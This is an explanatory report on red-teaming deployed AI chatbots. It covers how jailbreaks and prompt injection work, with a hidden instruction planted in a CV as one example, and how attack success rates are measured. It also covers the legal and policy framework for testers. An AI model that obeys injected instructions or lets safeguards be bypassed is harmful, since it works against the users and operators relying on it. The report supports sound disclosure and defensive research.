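# Adversarial testing of deployed AI models as a source of threat intelligence, and its ethics

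## What it means to test a released AI system by attacking it

Adversarial testing of a released AI system means using the system as a hostile person would, to learn what such a person could get from it. The system tested is a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the developer can use through an app, a programming interface or another company's product. Testers mainly prompt the model as an attacker would and record what it produces or does, a method called adversarial elicitation. Security professionals call the wider activity of testing a system by acting as its attacker "red-teaming". The term now covers uninvited outsiders as well as hired teams, and much of the work happens on platforms the testers do not own.

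Suppose a garden shop puts a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from an AI company and a page of the shop's own instructions about compost and delivery times. A researcher with no connection to either firm poses as a customer with bad intentions, and after a few refusals the chatbot gives her help that the AI company's rules prohibit. She takes a screenshot. Her test raises the questions of what she has learned, whether she should tell the shop, the AI company or both, and whether she had any right to run the test.

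### The product around the model

Her screenshot doesn't show why the chatbot gave the prohibited answer, because she attacked a whole system and not just a language model. A language model on its own turns text into more text. The shop's chatbot adds hidden instructions that precede every conversation, filters that check the customer's message or the model's reply, and perhaps tools that let the model look up an order or issue a refund. The shop's instructions may have made the model too obliging, the shop may never have switched on a filter that the AI company offers, or the same model may have answered the same way anywhere.

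*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that components that are safe on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. So a vulnerability found on the shop's page may not exist everywhere the model is used, and the page may be vulnerable even if the model passes tests on its own.

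Connected tools make the second inference especially risky. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment that compared how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, behaved as a chatbot and as an agent operating a web browser. The attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited result) was 12% in chat and 74% in the browser, where the researchers used only direct requests. Newer models may show a smaller gap, but the result is still a reason not to treat a chat test as a test of the product.

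The model's name alone does little to identify what the researcher tested. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, version, access channel and location. The developer and the company whose product uses the model can also each change their part without announcing it. The researcher may therefore be unable to reproduce an answer a few days later, and she may never learn whether someone fixed the problem or she just got lucky the first time.

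A test before release helps a developer decide whether to release a model and what to repair first, but the testers may not be working on the version the public will get. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six publicly described exercises and found that expert teams sometimes received versions without safety guardrails, which are useful for finding out what a model is capable of. A test after release shows what a stranger with an ordinary account can get from the system today, with whatever instructions, filters and tools are running. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers deploy a system in settings that nobody considered during development.

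### Jailbreaks, injections, flaws and vulnerabilities

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. If the shop's chatbot declines to write fake five-star reviews, a safeguard has worked. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A customer who gets the chatbot to swear by presenting the exchange as a game has jailbroken it, even though this harms nobody. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems, it gave rude language as an example of a jailbreak that does not qualify.

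Sources disagree about how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reserve the term for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards on a wide variety of harmful requests. OpenAI (2026), in a separate bounty for biological risks, pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat a predefined challenge on a single subject, biosafety. A technique could win that bounty but fail on questions about burglary. At the shop, a harmless universal jailbreak would be one trick that produces swearing, fake reviews and gossip about a rival nursery.

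In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and these make the model act against the user's interests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The attack can succeed because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's hidden line as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

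"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. If the chatbot explains the refund policy correctly in English but wrongly in Welsh, that is a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a flaw from an incident, which is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed the broader term because many reports of biased models did not fit the definition of a vulnerability used by the CVE programme, the software industry's public catalogue of security faults. That definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

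A security vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is a reproducible flaw that an attacker can exploit and that has a specific, feasible fix. For example, if the chatbot reveals a customer's address to anyone who types in that customer's order number, the shop can fix this by checking who is logged in. Organizations disagree about whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) excludes them from its policy on assigning CVE numbers. NVIDIA similarly holds that the CVE catalogue exists for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and that most attacks on AI exploit either a model's normal operation or the design of the application around it. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" that the forum's members, the large AI developers, share with one another. The narrow sense seems more useful because it separates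 faults that a company can fix from behaviour that it may only be able to make rarer. Other sources may use the broader sense, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

Threat intelligence is assessed information about who might attack, by what means and with what effect, prepared so that a defender can act on it. None of these findings meets that definition yet. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the work as combining research on possible weaknesses with evidence from real incidents, attackers' known methods and the circumstances in which the system operates. The shop would have threat intelligence if it received a note reporting that several people have been tricking retail chatbots into issuing discount codes and that the trick works on its own chatbot, and advising it to remove the model's access to the discount tool until someone has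 fixed the problem. The researcher's screenshot shows a means and suggests an effect, but gives no information about who might attack.

The usual starting point for deciding whom she should tell is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the responsible companies about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. Someone who finds the address leak writes to the shop, waits the agreed thirty days and then posts an account of it. Aspen Digital traces the practice to a time when companies tended to see security researchers as attackers and learned of faults in their products without warning. Coordinated disclosure gave researchers some protection and gave companies time to fix flaws. At least two companies are responsible for the prohibited answer, and there may be more if other firms' models fail in the same way.

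### Who does the testing

People who attack AI systems for legitimate reasons differ more in their access and obligations than in their techniques. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Tester | Usual access | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Bare model, filters, internal logs | Employment contract; the developer controls what becomes public |
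| Contractors | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes with safeguards off | Contract and non-disclosure agreement |
| Government institutes | Early access by agreement, or the public product | Public mandate; terms agreed with the developer |
| Security firms | A client's product, such as the shop's chatbot | The client's contract; the AI company's terms still apply |
| Academics | Programming interface, on an ordinary account | Terms of use; ethics review; scholarly norms |
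| Journalists and campaign groups | Public product | Terms of use; editorial or organisational standards |
| Hobbyists | Public product | Terms of use and the general law |

One organisation can occupy several rows. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tests models before release for developers including OpenAI and after release for governments, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, a profile of its chief executive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounty programmes for the most dangerous weapons both require participants to keep their findings secret, so a hobbyist or academic who joins one ends up in nearly the same position as a contractor. Someone who stays outside can speak freely but gives up most of the protection, because probing for harmful output generally breaks the developer's usage policy and a safe harbour (a promise not to pursue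 researchers who test in good faith) may not cover it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since they find jailbreaks and want to report them, but the dilemma follows from the terms they quote.

Access and time also affect what a tester finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds of volunteers or paid workers had little time and could reach the models only through a programming interface. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so areas that took more effort could go untested. Experts with looser limits tested more deeply. In a separate case, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported that red-teamers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried.

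The uninvited testers also contribute a different idea of what counts as a problem. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They complain that the public can evaluate only systems that companies have already built. The complaint is fair, but it applies to nearly everyone who tests a deployed model from outside, including the researcher at the garden shop.

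### What carries over from cybersecurity

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. Over the following decades, security professionals developed practices that Sinha and colleagues would like AI testers to adopt: imitating a particular adversary rather than attackers in general, agreeing rules of engagement with the system's owner beforehand, reporting findings through established channels, and maintaining shared tools.

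Methods inherited from software security testing fit language models imperfectly. Many software faults can be triggered at will once they are understood, but a language model typically picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. For its safety bounty, OpenAI requires that a prompt injection against another person's AI agent work at least half the time. This is a sensible way to keep the number of reports manageable, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which a criminal could try on a thousand shoppers and expect to work on about a hundred.

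People can disagree about what counts as a breach. Almost anyone would call it a breach if a stranger read the customer database. Advice on a slug poison that can also kill dogs is harder to classify, because a garden shop might want its chatbot to give that advice and a dog owner might not. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. The definition of a flaw does not settle this, because it depends on a policy that somebody has to write.

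The most serious mismatch concerns repair. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because the way language models work leads them to confuse data with instructions. Sinha and colleagues agree that AI has unpatchable flaws but deny that this sets it apart. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and an insecure protocol for routing internet traffic have both been around for years, and engineers deal with them by blocking particular attacks and making the rest harder to carry out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about jailbreaks, saying that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of one, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They report that Google regards such problems as needing long-term work across disciplines. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because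 a company may well be able to block the trick used at the garden shop and its close variants this week without being able to rule out new ones.

### The charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues object that testers, targets and standards of harm vary so much that the word "red-teaming" may not mean much when a company announces that it has done some. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, but did not say who should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the results. The six exercises also varied. Some ran once and others in repeated rounds; some had a definite target such as national security and others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Only three led to the publication of specific examples. Feffer and colleagues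 conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without making anyone safer. They relied on public documents and allow that companies may do better work in private, so their criticism applies to the public use of the term and not to everything done under it.

Singh and colleagues also note that "adversarial" is used loosely, sometimes referring to malicious users and sometimes to any stress test, including one for factual errors. Majumdar and colleagues add that testers focus on models and neglect the systems and organisations around them, and that testing is just for show without a process for acting on the findings.

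*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which Feffer and two of his fellow critics also co-wrote, offers the best reply, which is to tie each test to a threat model, an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what he wants, what resources he has and how he is likely to proceed. This also requires researchers to check whether the attacker could get the same thing more easily elsewhere, for instance from a web search, a comparison that jailbreak research has often skipped. For the garden shop, the statement might describe a person with no technical skill, no account and one free evening, who wants the prohibited help and does not care which chatbot supplies it. The researcher can then test whether the chatbot gives the same answer on a second evening, whether the answer is correct, and whether a search engine would have supplied it sooner.

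However, a tight threat model can miss unexpected failures. Feffer and colleagues observe that developers often keep theirs broad on purpose, hoping for varied attacks, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might fail. The attacks were not always varied, as with the volunteers who kept repeating the easy ones. Sinha and colleagues also allow speculative threat models, provided that testers ground them in reality and then stick to them. That seems right for deployed models, because some of their attackers are people nobody anticipated.

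## Whether a tester has permission

The researcher at the garden shop did not ask anyone for permission before she started typing. To find out whether she should have, it is practical to start with the most specific rules, which are the shop's terms of use, and then check the AI company's usage policy, any bug bounty or disclosure policy that either firm publishes, and finally computer-crime and copyright law. She has to check each of them separately because a company's invitation to test does not change the criminal law, and her account can stay closed even if a prosecutor declines to charge her.

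### The companies' own rules

Terms of service are the legal conditions a user accepts by using a product, and a usage policy lists what the company allows and prohibits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms, and the company may respond by closing the account or suing. Usage policies generally prohibit trying to elicit a range of undesirable output, including much that is legal. A successful adversarial test therefore usually breaks the policy, and the breach is clearer when the finding is more serious.

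If the shop's terms don't mention testing, she has only the permission every customer has, which is to ask about things like compost and delivery times. The AI company's usage policy applies to her less directly, since the shop accepted it when it rented the model and she may never have seen it. But the AI company may be able to tell only that the shop's account is producing prohibited answers, so any account it suspends would be the shop's. She therefore has good reason to write to the shop first, even if she isn't obliged to.

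If either firm has authorised testing, it has usually done so in a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for outsiders who look for faults. Such a policy may not cover her testing or protect her from a lawsuit. A company can pay for reports without promising not to sue, and it can protect people who probe its login page while prohibiting jailbreaks. She should check who decides whether she acted in good faith. In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that point, which considerably weakens a promise not to sue. She should also check when the protection begins. HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programmes for other organisations, warns that some promises depend on terms the researcher accepts only when she submits a report, which leaves the status of her earlier testing in doubt.

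### One product, three companies

The shop rents its model from an AI company, which may run the model on a third firm's servers. Each of the three can give permission only for what it controls.

| Company | What its permission can cover | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Garden shop | Its page, its hidden instructions, its order-lookup tool | The AI company's usage policy; the host's rules |
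| AI company | The model's behaviour, its own filters, its own terms | The shop's tools and customer records; the host's servers |
| Hosting company | Its servers, its accounts, any filters it adds | The shop's page; the AI company's usage policy |

Suppose the researcher relies on the AI company's generous safe harbour while she gets prohibited help from the shop's chatbot. The AI company has promised not to pursue her over what its model wrote, but that promise doesn't bind the shop. If her prompts also make the chatbot look up a stranger's order, she has reached the shop's records, which the AI company had no right to give her access to. If the shop hires her instead, she may examine the order tool, but the AI company can still treat her prompts as a breach and suspend the shop. The host's permission matters most if she sends heavy automated traffic or tries to reach the servers themselves.

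The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites comments in which HackerOne raised this situation: the owner of a model joins a research access programme, but the companies that deploy the model do not. One way to handle it is to get a deploying company's promise not to take legal action before sending it a report. GitHub, the code-hosting company, may share the substance of a finding with an affected third party, but only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her. It reveals her name only with her written permission. These protections help the researcher after the test but do not authorise it.

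She could avoid dealing with the shop by buying her own access to the same model, or avoid all three companies by downloading a model with public weights and running it on her own computer. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason, since local users needed no account that Meta could close. However, she would no longer be testing the shop's chatbot, and even a downloaded model comes with a licence. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

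### American computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. It covers access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is allowed, and it allows both criminal charges and civil lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues think an AI developer could use it to sue a researcher for accessing a model in an unintended way, though they acknowledge that applying it to adversarial prompts is legally complicated. They also point out that when OpenAI tried to get a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

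The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), the Court held that the ban on unauthorised access does not apply to people who are entitled to access data but do so for an improper purpose. That should help someone who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot for things its owner does not want it to provide.

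The Justice Department went further in May 2022 and, for the first time, directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, gives the definition that most later documents borrow. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. She must also work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use what she learns primarily to improve the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, stresses that the definition depends on both what the researcher did and what she intended. A dated plan written before testing began would be useful evidence of intent.

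Under the same policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. The department reserves its effort for people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of the computer closed to them, such as other users' emails. Getting the chatbot to give prohibited gardening advice looks like a breach of terms. Typing in strangers' order numbers to collect their addresses looks much more like reading their emails, and someone who did it would need to meet the definition of good-faith research. That would be hard to claim if they carried on after the first address.

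The policy binds federal prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing charges under the Act. It has no effect on civil claims, according to JD Supra, so companies can still sue. The policy replaced one from 2014, and because it is not a statute, a later administration could replace it too.

The definition also covers only testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the chatbot gives worse service to customers with foreign names. Her test involves no break-in or data leak. The definition does mention "safety", but only in the part about how she uses her findings. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language reassured security researchers but does not necessarily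 apply to all AI research. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI.

This gap may matter less in criminal law than it seems to, because asking a public chatbot for biased answers is hard to describe as unauthorised access. It matters more when companies copy the definition into their own promises. IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) follows the department's wording closely and adds that the researcher must avoid harm to IBM. Someone who finds that a company's chatbot is prejudiced might reasonably wonder whether publishing the result would count as harming the company.

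### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Researchers worried that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards might break this law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the following three years (Federal Register, 2024).

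In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and a group of academics, among others, then asked for a broader exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing for discriminatory, infringing or otherwise harmful output. Their proposal became Class 4 in the 2024 proceeding. Opponents considered it far too broad. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would extend to any disc player containing AI.

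The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed the request for an exemption from section 1201 to AI systems that companies offer as online services, then recommended refusing it. The Librarian followed her recommendation. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their closed platforms rather than from section 1201. The companies could suspend accounts, limit requests or change the model without notice, and an exemption would not stop them.

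Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. They had identified three kinds of barrier, starting with user accounts. Most district courts that have considered the matter hold that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks authorisation. Perlmutter applied this to researchers who open a new account after a ban, though she said she was not approving of the practice. Another barrier was rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. One workaround was to wait longer between requests, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do that.

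The third barrier was the safeguards themselves. Unlike a password system, which requires a particular piece of information, a chatbot's filters will let through a near-infinite variety of prompts. The evidence also did not show that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a model has been trained not to reveal, would be circumvention. Perlmutter disagreed, though only on the evidence before her. She also warned that breaking into a login system by technical means could well fall under section 1201.

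So the researchers lost their bid for an exemption partly because they probably did not need one. Perlmutter reasoned that granting it might imply that anyone it did not cover was breaking the law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying that the decision concerned the scope of section 1201 and not the merits of the research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue. The Copyright Office opened the next round in 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. Any exemptions it renews would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

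The proceeding also considered whether fear of legal action had stopped useful research, and Perlmutter was not convinced that it had. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension, but the team had tested four American chatbots without reporting any trouble. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its product reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the fees. Perlmutter did not find that section 1201 had deterred anyone in either case. Her conclusion was fair on the evidence she had, but that evidence consisted largely of published studies, which would not include projects that researchers had abandoned out of caution.

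### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Southen also co-wrote the safe harbour paper, published in March 2024, seven months before the copyright decision. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that all seven published acceptable-use rules but none fully protected people who tested for breaches of them.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a user's requests | Offered an appeal |
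|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; extended in January 2024 to some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Little or not at all | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or not at all | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | Little or not at all | No | No |
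| Midjourney | None | Little or not at all | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbour, but it allowed stress testing if users reported prohibited output | Little or not at all | No | No |

OpenAI made its extension after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors still found its scope unclear. They knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often by Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how many of those suspensions were mistakes. They based their wider account of how researchers behave on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they acknowledge left out people who had been deterred altogether.

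They proposed two separate promises, one to protect testers from lawsuits and one to protect them from bans. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its own terms that would prohibit the work. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The legal safe harbour would cover only civil claims by that company. It would not prevent criminal prosecution or protect testers who create material that is illegal to create even for research.

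A technical safe harbour would protect a tester's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, let them appeal suspensions, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. For most testers, this is probably more valuable than a promise not to sue. Suing an academic would be expensive and embarrassing for the company, but suspending her account takes little effort and can also end her other projects.

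In return, researchers would test only systems within the policy's scope, promptly report what they found, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt services or deliberately access other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

An open letter supporting the proposal drew more than 350 signatures, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same authors. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to US policymakers that Congress had encouraged bug bounties and protections for security research but had not yet done so for AI safety. Nearly a year after the original paper, the Stanford brief found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

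### What companies permit in 2026

Developers have since widened some of their invitations to testers, as with the OpenAI bounty for safety problems described in the previous section. Such a bounty authorises particular tests. Others remain under the ordinary terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave found generally prohibit probing for harmful output. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tight control over outside research. OpenAI vets applicants to its network of external red-teamers, commissions the work and chooses who gets it, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

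Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. The researcher must do only the minimum needed to show that the vulnerability probably exists. She must not delete data, take it away, or reveal the vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. These rules are reasonable for someone who finds the address leak, but they are harder to apply to a study of how often a model gives dangerous advice, which may need hundreds of attempts and may find no vulnerability in the narrow sense.

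HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January. Any customer can adopt this standard statement, alone or with HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research. The AI version covers unintended outputs, safety bypasses and other model behaviour that may not count as a security fault. An adopting company agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if somebody else pursues a claim over authorised work.

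HackerOne's guidance addresses two complaints about earlier policies. Under it, a company should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it may not retroactively withdraw protection that already applies. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established good practice. The guidance does not provide an independent judge, so a disagreement they can't resolve could still end up in court.

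The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the garden shop adopted it, the shop could authorise tests of its page and its order tool, but it could not waive the AI company's usage policy or stop the AI company from suspending an account. The shop could give a court useful evidence that the researcher had its permission, but it could not end a claim by the AI company. A statement of authorisation from either firm weakens any accusation of unauthorised access, but the state decides whether to bring charges. Adopting the promise also does not change the scope of a company's programme, so a tester who sees the safe harbour badge still has to check that the programme covers the chatbot.

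HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. Its announcement lists Anthropic among the organisations that trust it with their security, which shows only that Anthropic is a customer. Adoption of the older safe harbour, the Gold Standard, suggests that uptake could be slow. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account in May and found that 171, or 29%, had adopted the Gold Standard. The underlying data are private, so others cannot verify the count. HackerOne now switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version.

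### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, hacking is prosecuted under national laws that must meet a shared minimum. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system without right, at least where the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Under its recitals, which guide interpretation but do not bind as the articles do, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. This resembles the American charging policy. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 also encourages member states to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. Member states are not required to do either, so researchers' protection may vary by country.

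The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. It is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure. However, the promise not to retaliate accompanies a commitment to give evaluators access under criteria that each company publishes, so it seems to protect people whom the company has admitted and may not cover someone testing through an ordinary account.

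The wording of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and she knows it. Access is unauthorised if she lacks the consent of someone entitled to control it. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research, so a British tester relying on one would need to check whether a later amendment added it. Someone who types into a public chatbot has consent to use it, but it is hard to say whether that consent still holds when she tries to defeat its safeguards. The safest option is written permission from the company entitled to control access. Some public bodies already give such permission for conventional security research. HackerOne, for example, lists the UK Ministry of Defence among the organisations with a safe harbour.

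### Whether a safe harbour would protect abusers

Developers could object that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell research from misuse without significantly burdening developers, and that the objections to their proposal deserve more study.

They answer that legal protection would depend on what the researcher did, not on what she called herself. Someone who sold the output, harmed other users or ignored the disclosure rules would not meet the conditions and could still be sued. The Justice Department takes the same approach to criminal charges, and gives the example of someone who finds vulnerabilities in devices in order to extort their owners. This seems enough to answer the worry about lawsuits, because a court would judge the conduct after the fact, with evidence from both sides.

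It works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees dangerous requests has to decide quickly whether to cut them off. The paper suggests that researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, topics, timeline and the key that identifies their requests. If an account then triggered an alarm, the company could compare the account's activity with the registered plan. The company could suspend an unregistered account as usual. It could also suspend a registered one if it still had concerns, but it would have to give its reasons to the researcher's institution, and the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Alternatively, universities and other trusted bodies could approve researchers themselves and answer for any misuse.

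Registration would make it harder for an abuser to invent an excuse afterwards, though a patient abuser could still register a plausible project in advance. It would also cost the developer money, even if every tester were honest. In the copyright proceeding, Perlmutter had reservations about authorising people to use other companies' servers without permission, partly because running large models at high volume is expensive and the expense might affect free or cheap services for everyone else. Limiting the number of requests would address much of that concern. The exclusion of independent testers is harder to fix, because the proposed criteria for protecting an account include affiliation with a recognised research institution. A hobbyist who found the same flaw as an affiliated researcher would not meet them.

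## Designing the test and measuring the result

Suppose the garden shop and the AI company both agree to let the researcher test the chatbot. Her screenshot shows that it gave a prohibited answer once, but not whether it would do so for one in two hostile customers or one in ten thousand. She decides to measure how often the chatbot will write fake five-star reviews, which the AI company's rules prohibit. The rate she finds will depend on both the chatbot and the choices she makes before testing it.

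### The attacker and the harm

The shop's threat model describes a person with no technical skill and one free evening. To run a test, she has to turn that description into limits. Her attacker will write ordinary English, use no special software, spend nothing and give up after 50 tries. An attacker this weak is realistic, since Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. They also note that most testing is only in English, so she might add Welsh if the shop has Welsh-speaking customers.

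A test result is hard to interpret unless the testers state their budget. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 to get harmful responses from six models. By contrast, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. A model that withstands a $50 attack may still fail under a search on that scale.

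A success rate may be the wrong measure for a skilled and persistent attacker. Once he has a universal jailbreak he can keep using it, so the time he needed to find it matters more than the number of early attempts that failed. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the effort of finding a universal jailbreak as a measure of progress. That effort had grown, though AISI could still bypass every system it tested. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, adds that a harmful process can take many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that works consistently.

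She also has to define the harm narrowly enough for two people to agree on whether it occurred, and "harmful content" is too broad for that. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on 15 commercial models, found that attacks made over several turns of conversation succeeded 3.7% of the time on requests about bomb threats and 61.3% of the time on requests about murder. These figures come from only 54 and 75 attacks, but they show how much an overall rate can depend on the mix of requests. Cisco's team also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so its figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

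### The product and the conversation

The researcher wants to know what a customer can get from the model, so she tests it through the shop's page, which includes the shop's instructions and any filter the shop has switched on. The AI company's programming interface would let her fix the model's settings and send hundreds of requests quickly, but it would leave out the instructions and the filter.

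Conley and Chang used the programming interface to compare models under the same conditions, and they warn that their results do not describe finished products. Turning on one setting, the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. Someone using a shop's chatbot would probably not know which mode the shop had chosen.

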